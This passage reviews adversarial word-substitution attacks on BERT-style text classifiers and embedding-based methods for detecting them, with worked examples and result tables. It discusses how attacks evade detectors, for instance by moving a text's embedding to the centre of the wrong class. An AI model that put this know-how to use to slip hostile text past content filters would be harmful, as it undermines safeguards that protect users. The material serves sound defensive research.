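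Participants gave the correct label to 88.8% of the original texts and 71.9% of the altered ones. They thought a computer had altered 60.3% of the attacked texts, but they also suspected 21.4% of the originals. The four attacks from the previous section differ a great deal:

| Attack | Single swaps that keep the meaning (Hauser and colleagues) | Texts that keep their label (Dyrmishi and colleagues) | Meaning kept, from 1 to 4 (Dyrmishi and colleagues) | Texts that readers thought altered (Dyrmishi and colleagues) |
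|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 24% | 85.9% | 2.47 | 61.5% |
| PWWS | 13% | 74.8% | 2.09 | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 7% | 71.1% | 2.07 | 63.9% |
| BAE | 3% | 55.4% | 1.70 | 50.6% |

Both studies rank the attacks in the same order by how well they preserve meaning, but they support different conclusions about TextFooler. Its word swaps usually change the meaning, yet readers label its texts almost as accurately as unaltered ones, and the difference is not statistically significant. Most of its successful attacks on sentiment classifiers are therefore real classifier errors.

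BAE's texts, by contrast, raised the least suspicion of the four attacks, which is consistent with its use of a language model to pick words that suit the sentence. But readers agreed with the original label only 55.4% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Because there were only two labels, readers agreed with the supposedly fooled classifier in the other 44.6% of readings.

Dyrmishi and colleagues deliberately included texts with a few percent to 40% of their words changed, so their sample may not match what an attack normally produces. They found no correlation between the share of words changed and whether the label stayed the same, but heavier changes made the texts less clear and more suspicious.

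### Language models as judges

More recent evaluations use language models to judge far more texts than volunteers could read. In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to label texts from five attacks on BERT that use only its predicted label, not its confidence score. On the short film reviews of MR, GPT-4o gave the correct label to 91.5% of the originals and to between 61% and 66% of the altered texts. On IMDB's long reviews, it gave the correct label to 93.3% of the originals, to 89% to 92% of the altered texts from four of the attacks, and to 61% of those from the fifth, an early genetic attack.

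Guo and colleagues also had ten volunteers label a sample. The results were very similar, at 63% to 70% on MR and 87% to 91% on IMDB for the same four attacks. Long texts thus seem more likely to keep their labels, because a long review contains many other signs of the writer's opinion. On AG News, GPT-4o identified the right topic in 73% to 87% of the altered texts but reported fully understanding only 10% to 16% of them. There is no matching figure for the unaltered news texts, so the attacks may not have caused all of that confusion.

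A language model used as a judge may also be too lenient, approving altered texts simply because they look nearly identical to the originals. *perturber* (2026) describes a service that makes changes meant to preserve a text's meaning. A Llama 3.3 judge rated 74% of the service's word-level changes as meaning-preserving. The evaluation also measured how much each text had changed, to account for possible leniency.

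In *AtomEval*, Cen, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied attacks in which language models rewrite false claims to get them past a fact-checking classifier. They counted an attack as successful only if the original false claim could still be recovered from the rewrite. In the most extreme case, this cut the success rate from 78.4% to 0.27%, because the rewrites had dropped the false detail. Their method breaks each claim into separate facts before comparing them. When they skipped that step and judged each rewrite as a whole, human annotators had rejected about 40% of the rewrites that passed.

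### Why the automatic checks miss these changes

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, looked at the attacked texts in Yoo and colleagues' detection benchmark. They counted a replacement as a true synonym only if WordNet lists it under the sense the original word has in that sentence. For example, "commend" can replace "recommend" in "I highly recommend it", but "urge" does not qualify because WordNet lists it under a different sense of "recommend".

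Only 20.2% of the 26,600 word replacements PWWS made in AG News texts met this standard. Another 75.4% were synonyms of some other sense, and 3.8% were different forms of the same word. The standard is strict, since a word can fit a sentence well without WordNet listing it as a synonym. Software also identified the senses and may have misidentified some. Still, these figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that PWWS mostly swaps synonyms.

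The similarity checks can't make up for poor replacement words. Chiang and Lee replaced words in AG News texts with antonyms and found that the Universal Sentence Encoder rated the results about as similar to the originals as when they used synonyms. The similarity generally stayed above 0.80 even when the replacements were random common words. The encoder gives similar vectors to texts that share most of their words, even when the other words change the meaning.

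### TF-adjusted

Morris and colleagues built a stricter version of TextFooler, known as TF-adjusted, to see how many attacks would survive better checks. It keeps TextFooler's greedy search but changes the limits:

- The similarity between a word and its replacement must be at least 0.9, up from 0.5.
- The similarity between the original and altered texts must be at least 0.98, according to a BERT encoder trained to compare sentences.
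- LanguageTool must find no new grammatical errors.

Both similarity thresholds were chosen from human ratings. For the sentence threshold, people rated 100 altered texts generated at each of five settings from 0.95 to 0.99. At 0.98, raters agreed on average that the changes preserved the meaning.

| Dataset | TextFooler success | TF-adjusted success | Meaning score, TextFooler (1–5) | Meaning score, TF-adjusted (1–5) |
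|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |

TF-adjusted's altered texts were also harder to spot than TextFooler's. When people judged whether an MR sentence was real or computer-altered, they were right 69.2% of the time with TextFooler and 58.8% with TF-adjusted, compared with 50% for guessing.

The word similarity limit accounts for most of the reduction in the attack's success rate. Without it, success on the three datasets rises to between 53% and 87%. Removing the grammar check raises success by about one percentage point at most.

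TF-adjusted's texts are closer in meaning to the originals than TextFooler's, but they aren't reliably good English. One reason is that its grammar checker, LanguageTool, misses many errors. When Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 wrong verb forms into each of 1,039 correct AG News sentences, LanguageTool reported only 0.97 errors per sentence. The high word similarity threshold adds to the problem, because the word vectors place different forms of a word closer together than true synonyms. TF-adjusted therefore often changes a verb's ending and leaves the sentence ungrammatical.

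TF-adjusted also produces few texts for testing a detector. Yoo and colleagues got only about 80 successful attacks from 1,700 SST-2 texts, or just under 5%. They left that combination out of their experiments, so their benchmark results don't cover the strictest attack on the shortest texts.

### Is BERT robust to valid substitutions?

Hauser and colleagues conclude that BERT is much more robust than attack papers suggest. Part of their evidence comes from tests of TextFooler, whose sentence check lets a text's meaning drift gradually. When they compared every version with the original at the same threshold, the attack's success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp. Raising the word similarity threshold to 0.8 and the sentence threshold to 0.90 reduced the rates further, to 7.5% and 11.1%.

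A better search over the same words raises the attack's success rate only slightly. On MR, a genetic algorithm under TF-adjusted's limits succeeded on 12.0% of texts, compared with 10.6% for the greedy search, and used over 160 times as many queries. BERT seems fairly robust to a few close synonyms.

Low success rates under strict limits can also understate the problem. Hauser and colleagues point out that TF-adjusted's thresholds exclude many swaps that their crowdworkers accepted. Attackers can also rephrase a text in ways other than swapping single words, and Morris and colleagues left open how BERT would fare against full paraphrases. Even a low rate may be enough for an attacker who can choose among texts. If each attempt has a 10.6% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker with 20 different reviews has an 89% chance that at least one will work.

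The two sides also judge attacks by different standards. If every word swap must preserve the meaning, few of the standard attacks are valid and BERT looks robust. If people only have to give the altered text the same label as the original, most of TextFooler's successful attacks on sentiment classifiers count, and BERT is easy to fool.

### Attackers who don't need natural text

Some attackers don't need to care whether their text reads well. *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) questions the requirement that changes go unnoticed. Morris and colleagues give the example of someone distributing an illegal PDF. The people who download it know that the uploader has altered it and don't mind, as long as the content is intact.

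*From Hero to Zéroe* (2020) similarly argues that attackers writing spam or social media posts only need human readers to be able to decipher the text. But it argues that these attackers are unlikely to use word substitution, because they would need access to the model or its predictions to find the right words. It studies misspellings and other character changes instead.

Other attackers need convincing text. Dyrmishi and colleagues note that a phishing email in strange English is unlikely to fool its recipient even if it passes the filter, and that hate speech defeats its purpose if it no longer reads as hateful. The right constraints therefore depend on what the attacker wants. Someone evading a filter can usually give up grammar and style as long as the message survives.

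### Detecting attacks or detecting poor English

These quality problems make detection results harder to interpret. The clean texts in a benchmark are mostly ordinary English, while many of the attacked texts contain wrong word senses, broken verb forms and words that are rare in the training data. In Hauser and colleagues' AG News experiments, the median word that TextFooler removed occurred 736 times in the training data, and the median replacement occurred 18 times. On Yelp, the figures were 4,240 and 19. A detector could therefore separate the two groups by recognizing awkward or unusual wording, without detecting anything specific to attacks.

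Such a detector would still catch texts altered by the current version of TextFooler, which may be useful. But it could also flag genuine reviews written in unusual or imperfect English and miss attacks that use fluent replacements.

If BAE turns a positive review into a negative one, the new review's embedding may belong among those of other negative reviews. A detector that doesn't flag it is then correct, but the benchmark counts it as a missed attack.

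Adding failed attacks to the test can separate these effects. Yoo and colleagues suggest this as a harder and perhaps more realistic setting. Failed attacks contain the same kinds of substitutions, but the classifier still labels them correctly. If a detector flags them as often as successful attacks, it is probably responding to the wording.

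## Ways to measure how unusual an embedding is

A detector computes a suspicion score for a text by comparing its embedding h with the embeddings of clean training texts only. The simplest score is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance from h to the average embedding of its class. This works badly if the class forms a long, thin cloud, because a point beside the cloud can be closer to the average than an ordinary point near one end.

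### Mahalanobis distance

A class-conditional Gaussian model describes each class k as a bell-shaped cloud with an average μₖ and a covariance matrix Σₖ, which holds the variance of each coordinate and how the coordinates vary together. Within a class, the probability density at h is proportional to exp(−½Dₖ²), where

Dₖ² = (h − μₖ)ᵀ Σₖ⁻¹ (h − μₖ).

Dₖ is the Mahalanobis distance. The density falls as the distance grows, so a detector can use Dₖ² as its suspicion score.

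In a two-dimensional example, suppose the class average is at (0, 0) and the variance is 4 horizontally and 0.25 vertically, with no correlation. The standard deviations are 2 and 0.5, and the squared Mahalanobis distance of a point (x, y) from the average is D² = x²/4 + y²/0.25.

| Point | Euclidean distance | Mahalanobis distance | Share of the class that is further out |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | √(9/4) = 1.5 | 32% |
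| (0, 1.5) | 1.5 | √(2.25/0.25) = 3 | 1.1% |

The point (0, 1.5) is only half as far from the average in a straight line, but the density there is 29 times lower.

If the coordinates are correlated, the same calculation works along the cloud's own axes, which are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, use the form

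D² = Σᵢ yᵢ²/λᵢ,

where yᵢ is the distance of h from the average along axis i, and the eigenvalue λᵢ is the variance along that axis.

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) applied the Mahalanobis distance to image classifiers. It used one covariance matrix Σ for all classes and measured the distance to the nearest class. The paper's justification is that modeling each class as a Gaussian with covariance Σ leads to the same kind of classifier as a softmax output layer. When we compare classes using Bayes' rule, the term hᵀΣ⁻¹h depends only on the embedding h, so it cancels. This leaves a linear score for each class, with weights Σ⁻¹μₖ, where μₖ is the class mean.

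The reverse doesn't follow, because a softmax layer can also work on clouds that aren't Gaussian. Kamoi and Kobayashi consider the shared covariance matrix unrealistic because the embeddings of a softmax classifier tend to spread outwards from the origin, with each class in its own direction, so the clouds should have different long axes. According to *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022), a practical reason for sharing the matrix is that there are typically too few examples to estimate a separate one for each class.

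Yoo and colleagues fit a separate covariance matrix Σₖ for each class of text and score the embedding h against the class that the classifier predicts. The log density then includes the term −½ ln det Σₖ, which is larger for classes whose embeddings form a compact cloud. Without this term, scores from different classes aren't comparable as densities, because a wide cloud gives small distances even where its density is low.

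### Why 768 dimensions cause trouble

A covariance matrix for 768-dimensional embeddings has 295,296 distinct entries to estimate. With 768 texts or fewer, the estimated variance is zero in at least one direction, so the matrix has no inverse. More text doesn't fully solve the problem. Yoo and colleagues found that the smallest eigenvalues for BERT and RoBERTa were around 10⁻¹². If the Gaussian model were exact, the squared Mahalanobis distance of a clean embedding would average 768, with a standard deviation of about 39. But a shift of only 0.001 along a direction with such a small eigenvalue adds (0.001)²/10⁻¹², or one million, to the squared distance.

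Near-duplicate coordinates are one source of tiny eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. If two coordinates each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.999, the eigenvalues are 1.999 for the direction in which they move together and 0.001 for the direction of their difference. In *IsoBN*, Zhou, Lin and Ren (2020) found large groups of highly correlated coordinates in BERT's [CLS] vectors before fine-tuning. On one dataset of sentence pairs, the standard deviations of individual coordinates ranged from 10⁻¹⁰ to 1.

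Yoo and colleagues attribute the problem partly to estimation error. When they simulated a 768-dimensional Gaussian, the estimated mean still had a relative error of around 10⁻³ after 16,384 samples. Under their worst-case bound, inverting the covariance matrix could amplify an error of that size to the order of 10⁹.

But small eigenvalues don't necessarily magnify sampling error, because the average is easy to estimate in a direction where the embeddings hardly vary. Rounding error and differences between training and new text seem more likely causes. An eigenvalue of 10⁻¹² means a standard deviation of 10⁻⁶, which is not far above the rounding error of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic for values near 1. Zhou and Srikumar found that fine-tuning makes the layouts of training and test embeddings less alike, which suggests that clean new texts could shift by much more than 10⁻⁶.

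### Kernel PCA and the minimum covariance determinant

Yoo and colleagues combine two standard fixes, using kernel PCA to remove directions from the embeddings and the minimum covariance determinant estimator to remove outlying texts from the data used to fit the Gaussian.

Ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the P axes along which the embeddings vary most and drops the others. Kernel PCA does the same after a nonlinear transformation, so it can also follow curved patterns. It never computes the transformed vectors themselves, only a similarity for each pair of training embeddings. Yoo and colleagues use

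k(h, h′) = exp(−γ‖h − h′‖²),

where γ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. They kept 100 components, and fitted them to a sample of 8,000 training texts because the table of pairwise similarities has to fit in memory. Dropping the low-variance components removes the tiny eigenvalues, which makes the covariance matrix safe to invert.

Kernel PCA maps all embeddings that are far from every training text to almost the same point, because their similarity to each training text is nearly zero. How unusual they look after this transformation depends on where that point is.

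Dropping directions can also discard evidence. In Kamoi and Kobayashi's study of an image classifier with 512-dimensional embeddings, the top 9 components were enough to classify images with the full 94.1% accuracy, but the other 503 alone were as good as the complete Mahalanobis distance at identifying images from a different dataset. Low-variance directions can therefore help a detector even when they don't improve classification. Kernel PCA helps only if the directions it drops contain more noise than evidence.

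The minimum covariance determinant estimator limits the effect of outliers in the training data, such as mislabelled reviews. Suppose five training embeddings lie at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 along some direction. Their average is 0 and their variance is 2, so a new text at 6 has a Mahalanobis distance of 4.2. Adding one outlier at 12 moves the average to 2 and raises the variance to 21.7. The new text's distance falls to 0.86, so the text looks normal.

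The estimator searches for the m embeddings, out of N, whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. The determinant measures how much space the embeddings take up, so this is the most compact subset. In the example, keeping five of the six points would exclude the outlier. Yoo and colleagues use the default m = (N + P + 1)/2. For a class with N = 4,000 texts and P = 100 components, m is about 2,050, just over half the texts. There are too many subsets to try them all, so the usual algorithm fits a Gaussian to one subset, keeps the m embeddings closest to it by Mahalanobis distance, and repeats until the subset stops changing.

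Fitting the measure to the compact centre of a class raises the scores of attacks, but also of unusual clean texts. The defender therefore has to set the threshold using clean data that includes these unusual texts.

### Anisotropy

Embeddings from BERT-style models don't spread evenly in all directions. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured this unevenness, or anisotropy, by the average cosine similarity between the vectors of randomly chosen words. The average would be 0 if the vectors were spread evenly, but it was above 0 in every layer of BERT, which means the vectors cluster in a cone.

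Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that a few coordinates cause most of this similarity. In the second-to-last layer of BERT before fine-tuning, token vectors had an average similarity of 0.51, and one of the 768 coordinates accounted for 88% of it. They also found that such coordinates respond strongly to full stops and to the first position in a text, which holds [CLS]. In most layers of RoBERTa, vectors from the first position had an average similarity to one another above 0.99. *Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation* (2026) reports similar values for the [CLS] vectors of DeBERTa without fine-tuning, from 0.992 to 0.999 depending on the type of input.

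A shared offset is enough to make cosine similarity uninformative. The embeddings (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98. After subtracting their average, (10, 0), they point in opposite directions, with a similarity of −1. Their Euclidean distance is 2 before and after the subtraction. *IsoScore* (2021) points out that subtracting the average makes data look isotropic by the cosine measure even if the cloud of points is still long and thin.

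Euclidean distance has a different weakness, because it mostly reflects the directions with the largest variance. In the two-dimensional example, the horizontal coordinate contributes 94% of the average squared distance between two clean embeddings. The effect in BERT depends on the layer. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the coordinate with the highest variance, the remaining distances explained 43% of the variation in the original distances in the second-to-last layer, but 99% in the last. Cosine similarity in the last layer depended much more on a single coordinate. Without the most influential one, the remaining similarities explained 21% of the variation in the original similarities.

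Mahalanobis distance subtracts the average embedding, which corrects for the offset, and divides by the variance along each axis, which corrects for the unequal spread. This division also inflates tiny shifts along directions with almost no variance.

Fine-tuning doesn't remove anisotropy. Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *How Does Fine-tuning Affect the Geometry of Embedding Space*, fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa to judge how similar two sentences are. The embeddings remained highly anisotropic, and in most layers the [CLS] vectors were more anisotropic than the rest. After fine-tuning, the high-variance directions contained most of the information useful for the task. Removing the 700 directions with the least variance lowered BERT's correlation with the correct similarity ratings only from 84.4% to 82.9%, while removing just the 12 with the most variance lowered it to 82.1%. A classifier's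 embeddings may differ, since it is trained to separate classes.

Some unevenness in how embeddings spread across directions is probably useful. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that perfectly even embeddings can be incompatible with the clusters a linear classifier relies on. A detector can therefore work in an anisotropic embedding space, provided its score accounts for the unequal spread.

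### Distances to neighbouring texts

A defender can compare h with the training embeddings closest to it, which avoids assuming any particular shape for the cloud. If r₁, …, rₖ are the distances from h to its k nearest neighbours, the simplest score is their average, (r₁ + … + rₖ)/k.

A single threshold on this average works only if clean embeddings are about equally dense everywhere. The local outlier factor removes that assumption by comparing the density around h with the density around its neighbours. Write N(h) for the k nearest neighbours of h, d(h, b) for the distance from h to a neighbour b, and rₖ(b) for the distance from b to its own k-th nearest neighbour. The calculation has three steps:

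1. The reachability distance from h to b is max{rₖ(b), d(h, b)}. Taking the larger value stops very small distances from distorting the result.
2. The local density ρ(h) is 1 divided by the average reachability distance from h to the texts in N(h).
3. The local outlier factor is the average of ρ(b)/ρ(h) over the texts b in N(h).

A local outlier factor near 1 is normal. If an embedding h is 2 units from its neighbours, its factor is about 4 when those neighbours are 0.5 units from each other and about 1 when they are also 2 units apart.

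Kernel density estimation uses all the training texts of the predicted class and gives closer ones more weight. Mahdavi, Keivandarian and Carvalho (2023), in *Adaptive Attack Detection in Text Classification*, describe a version for the last hidden layer, which amounts to

K(h) = (1/N) Σᵢ exp(−‖h − hᵢ‖²/σ²),

where h₁, …, h_N are the training embeddings of that class. A low value is suspicious. The bandwidth σ sets how far each training text's influence reaches. With σ = 1, a text at distance 1 contributes 0.37 to the sum and one at distance 3 contributes 0.0001. If σ is too small, almost every new text looks isolated. If it is too large, the estimate blurs the cloud into a single smooth bump.

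All three scores normally use Euclidean distance, so the directions with the most variance dominate them. They also become less informative in high dimensions, because near and far neighbours are harder to tell apart. If embeddings varied equally and independently in all 768 directions, the distances between random pairs would have a standard deviation of only 2.6% of their average, compared with 52% in two dimensions. Anisotropy reduces this problem, because most of the variation is in far fewer than 768 directions.

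### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from a point. Doubling a circle's radius multiplies its area by 2², and doubling a ball's radius multiplies its volume by 2³. The dimension is therefore the logarithm of the growth factor in area or volume divided by the logarithm of the growth factor in radius. For data, the share F(r) of texts within distance r of the embedding h replaces volume, and the LID is the limit of r·F′(r)/F(r) as r shrinks to zero.

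Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, estimate it from the k nearest neighbours of h:

LID(h) = −[(1/k) Σᵢ ln(rᵢ/rₖ)]⁻¹.

Neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 give a local intrinsic dimensionality estimate of 1.7. Neighbours at 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4 give 12.5, because all four are at almost the same distance. This can happen when a point lies off the surface that contains its neighbours. Only the ratios between distances matter, so multiplying every distance by ten leaves the estimate unchanged.

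LID can therefore differ between points whose neighbourhoods look equally dense. Ma and colleagues construct an example in which a normal point and an adversarial point both have 50 neighbours within the same radius, an average neighbour distance of 0.19 and a kernel density of 0.92. However, the LID is 1.53 for the normal point and 4.36 for the adversarial one.

They expect attacks on images to raise LID because an attacker can usually change every pixel, and so move the image in many directions that normal images don't use. It's less clear that this argument applies to text, where the attacker can only choose from a limited set of words. They train their detector on the LID values of both clean data and known attacks. A defender without examples of attacks could instead set a threshold on LID directly.

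*Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations* (Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues, 2021) derives upper and lower bounds on the LID of a point after an attacker has moved it. The bounds, especially the lower one, tend to rise the farther the attacker moves the point. This supports using LID to detect attacks that move an embedding far, but an attack that moves it only slightly may barely change its LID.

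### Halfspace-mass depth

A depth function measures how close a point is to the centre of a cloud. To compute halfspace-mass depth, draw a random flat boundary through the embedding space, find the share of training embeddings on the same side of it as h, and average over many boundaries:

depth(h) = E[P(H)],

where H is a random halfspace (everything on one side of a flat boundary) that contains h, and P(H) is the share of training embeddings in it. Points near the centre usually fall on the side with more embeddings, so a low depth is suspicious.

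In a one-dimensional example, nine training embeddings are at 1, 2, …, 9, with a boundary halfway between each neighbouring pair. The depth at 5 is 0.72. The depth at 10 is 0.5, because the eight boundaries leave 8, 7, …, 1 of the nine embeddings on the same side as 10, an average of half. The depth at 100 is also 0.5. If all the boundaries pass through the cloud of training embeddings, moving a point that is already outside the cloud further away can't lower its depth.

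*Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors* (Colombo, Picot and colleagues, 2023) uses halfspace-mass depth to score a text against its predicted class. It approximates the depth with 10,000 random directions and a sample of 32 training embeddings for each direction. The method needs no covariance matrix and doesn't assume a Gaussian shape. The score is not differentiable, so an attacker can't follow its gradient directly.

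Unlike Mahalanobis distance, this approximation is insensitive to small shifts in low-variance directions. A random direction in 768 dimensions is almost perpendicular to any given axis, so a shift of 0.001 along that axis typically moves the projection of h onto it by only about 0.00004. The score therefore avoids the numerical problems caused by tiny eigenvalues, but it also changes little when those directions contain evidence of an attack.

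### Distance to a learned manifold

The manifold conjecture suggests learning the surface on which normal embeddings lie and measuring how far h is from it. The defender trains a model to compress clean embeddings and restore them, then uses the restoration error as the suspicion score. With PCA, the surface is flat. If the columns of U are the top P eigenvectors, the reconstruction error is

R(h) = ‖(h − μ) − UUᵀ(h − μ)‖² = Σᵢ yᵢ², summed over i > P.

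An autoencoder can learn a curved surface. It consists of two neural networks, an encoder e that compresses h and a decoder g that reconstructs h from the result. The error is ‖h − g(e(h))‖².

In the two-dimensional example, keeping only the horizontal axis gives (0, 1.5) a squared error of 2.25 and (3, 0) an error of zero. But (300, 0) also has an error of zero, although no clean embedding would be anywhere near it. This is because reconstruction error measures the distance from the surface and ignores the position along it. A Gaussian fitted after ordinary PCA measures only the position within the P directions that PCA keeps. Mahalanobis distance on the full embedding takes into account both the distance from the surface and the position along it.

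Reconstruction error works as a score only if normal embeddings lie near a surface simple enough for the model to learn. Bernas and colleagues assume this only within small neighbourhoods, because other research has found that token embeddings often don't fit a single smooth surface. A surface fitted to all classes together can also include the empty space between them. For example, if PCA keeps the direction that joins two class averages, a point halfway between them may have almost no reconstruction error.

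### An attacked text in the middle of the wrong class

In a simplified two-dimensional example, the embeddings of film reviews form two round clouds, each with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The positive reviews are centred 3 units to the left of the decision boundary and the negative ones 3 units to the right. An attacker starts with a positive review at the centre of its cloud and replaces words until the classifier labels it negative.

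If the attack stops 0.1 units past the boundary, the text is 2.9 standard deviations from the centre of the negative class. Only about 1.5% of real negative reviews are further out, so a density score has a good chance of flagging it. If a few more swaps move the text to that centre, its Mahalanobis distance is zero, and it has many close neighbours, a high kernel density and a high depth.

No threshold can solve this, because a fitted score depends only on the embedding h. An attacked text therefore gets the same score as any unaltered negative review with the same embedding. More training data or a better density estimate wouldn't help either, because the true density in the middle of the negative class is high.

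Mahdavi and colleagues discuss three cases, in which the attacked text lies far from the wrong class, just outside it, or at its centre. They propose an extra training objective that pushes the two closest class averages further apart, so that more attacked texts fall in the empty space between classes, but they had not yet tested it. Even if it works, a text that reaches the centre of the wrong class will still look normal.

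Standard greedy attacks stop as soon as the label changes, so they often end near the boundary, as the attack on the ten-word review did. Real embeddings also have hundreds of directions that the two-dimensional picture leaves out, and word swaps can shift a text along any of them. An attacked text passes as normal only if it is ordinary in every direction that affects the score, not just along the line between the two classes.

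## Whether attacked texts leave the region of normal embeddings

The scores in the previous section can detect an attacked text only if its embedding lies where clean embeddings are rare. Word substitution doesn't guarantee this, because the attacker has to move the embedding across the decision boundary but could do so where clean embeddings are common.

### The off-manifold hypothesis and its rival

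The off-manifold hypothesis, which holds that adversarial examples lie outside the manifold of normal data, comes from research on images. Nguyen and Luu trace it to Tanay and Griffin, who proposed it in 2016 as an alternative to earlier explanations of adversarial examples.

A two-dimensional example shows how such attacks could be easy to make and also easy to detect. Suppose the embeddings of positive reviews are centred at (3, 0) and those of negative reviews at (−3, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 horizontally and 0.1 vertically. The manifold is then roughly the horizontal axis. A classifier that labels a review by the sign of x is right 99.9% of the time, and one that uses the sign of x + 5y is right 99.6% of the time, so training on clean data only weakly favours the first. The second classifier's decision boundary is tilted, so a positive review at (3, 0) can cross it by moving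 down just over 0.6 units, compared with 3 units along the horizontal axis. The downward move puts the review six standard deviations from the class average, where a Mahalanobis score would easily flag it.

*Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) gives a more general version of this argument. As the space gains dimensions that the data don't use, the change an off-manifold attack needs to make to each coordinate can become arbitrarily small. This helps explain why attacks on images need only tiny changes.

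The rival view is that many adversarial examples are ordinary errors, texts that the classifier would also get wrong if someone had written them with no intent to fool it. Nguyen and Luu cite Gilmer and colleagues (2018), who showed that adversarial examples also exist on the manifold, and Stutz and colleagues (2019), who found that resistance to these examples is essentially the same as accuracy on new data. An SST-2 sentence can have around 10¹⁷ versions, so even if only one in a billion were both natural and misclassified, an attacker would have 100 million to choose from.

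Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, compared on-manifold and off-manifold attacks. The true manifold of a real dataset is unknown, so they approximated on-manifold attacks in two ways. On real datasets, these succeeded more often than off-manifold attacks, even against classifiers trained to resist attacks. The cause of adversarial examples is also in dispute. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence* (2026) identifies high input dimension as a fundamental factor but leaves open whether adversarial examples come mainly from the geometry of the data or from the design of neural networks.

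If the rival view is right, a density-based detector has nothing to measure, and only a more accurate classifier will help.

Results for images don't settle which view holds for text. An attacker can't move a text's embedding in any direction they choose, because every version of the text has to be made of real words and pass through the encoder. Finding out where the embedding ends up requires experiments.

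### Textual Manifold-based Defense

Nguyen and Luu tested the hypothesis on text with Textual Manifold-based Defense. This method fits a generative model to clean [CLS] embeddings, replaces each new embedding with the closest one it finds among the model's outputs, and classifies the replacement. The distance between the two embeddings also estimates how far the text was from the manifold.

The generative model is an InfoGAN, which consists of three neural networks. A generator g turns random inputs into artificial embeddings. A discriminator T estimates the probability that an embedding is real, and the generator learns to fool it. The generator's input has two parts: c selects one of K separate pieces of the manifold, and z, a list of random numbers, sets the position within that piece. The third network, Q, tries to recover c from the finished embedding. Training looks for the solution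 to

min over g, Q; max over T: E[log T(h)] + E[log(1 − T(g(z, c)))] − λ E[log Q(c | g(z, c))].

The first two terms train the generator and the discriminator against each other. The last term rewards the generator for producing embeddings from which Q can recover c, so that different values of c correspond to different pieces. Nguyen and Luu also let the model learn how common each piece is, which removes surplus pieces. For BERT on IMDB, their best settings were 50 pieces and 40 random numbers.

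The generator must produce separate pieces because clean embeddings form clusters. A continuous generator with z as its only input would produce a single connected region, including the empty space between clusters. When Nguyen and Luu tried one for BERT on IMDB, average reconstruction error rose only from 3.12 to 3.71, but the defended classifier's accuracy under BERT-Attack fell from 33.7% to 4.3%.

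For a new embedding h, the projection has three steps:

1. Q assigns h to a piece c*.
2. The method draws k random values of z and generates an embedding g(z, c*) from each.
3. It keeps the generated embedding ĥ that is closest to h. The distance to the manifold is ‖h − ĥ‖.

The score depends on both h's distance from the surface and how often the generator samples the part of the surface near h. Because the method tries only a random sample of positions, h can score high even when it lies on the surface, if the generator rarely samples that part. This seems to help the defence. Accuracy under attack fell slightly when k was too large, and Nguyen and Luu suggest that a larger sample includes improbable values of z, which can fit h closely without giving a natural embedding. Refining z by gradient descent also lowered accuracy, to between 26.5% and 33.1%, compared with 33.7% for sampling alone.

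### Attacked texts compared with random substitutions

To test the off-manifold hypothesis, Nguyen and Luu measured this distance for clean IMDB test reviews, the same reviews after BERT-Attack, and the same reviews with random words replaced by synonyms. The random replacement changed the same share of words as BERT-Attack did on average. They ran the experiment on the pretrained transformers BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet.

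On all three models, the distances were almost the same for the randomly altered reviews as for the clean ones, but clearly larger for the attacked reviews. None of the clean reviews had been in the training data, so their small distances don't come from the generator memorizing them. Nguyen and Luu conclude that the off-manifold hypothesis holds for text. They plot the distributions but give no AUROC or other measure of overlap, so the result shows that the groups differ, but not how reliably distance identifies a single attacked review.

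Judging by the random substitutions, changing about 4% of a review's words usually leaves its embedding among the clean ones. BERT-Attack has a different effect because it searches for the few changes that move the classifier's output most.

### The effect of projecting embeddings back

If attacked embeddings lie off the manifold, moving them back onto it should restore many correct labels. The table shows accuracy under attack with and without the defence. All the attacks had the same limits.

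| Dataset | Classifier | PWWS | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | BERT | 39.2% → 70.0% | 27.9% → 50.0% | 39.0% → 55.2% |
| AG News | RoBERTa | 44.1% → 68.3% | 34.5% → 54.0% | 44.5% → 56.7% |
| IMDB | BERT | 6.5% → 38.7% | 2.3% → 44.2% | 1.0% → 33.7% |
| IMDB | RoBERTa | 4.4% → 60.5% | 1.0% → 66.8% | 0.1% → 51.6% |
| Yelp | BERT | 13.7% → 36.8% | 10.5% → 40.9% | 2.8% → 28.6% |
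| Yelp | RoBERTa | 37.0% → 68.9% | 20.1% → 70.9% | 9.0% → 51.0% |

Accuracy on clean text changed by at most 0.1 percentage points in these cases. The defence roughly doubled the time to classify 1,000 IMDB reviews, from 27 to 56 seconds. It worked less well for the larger version of BERT on AG News, where clean accuracy fell by 1.8 points and accuracy under BERT-Attack rose only from 26.2% to 30.0%.

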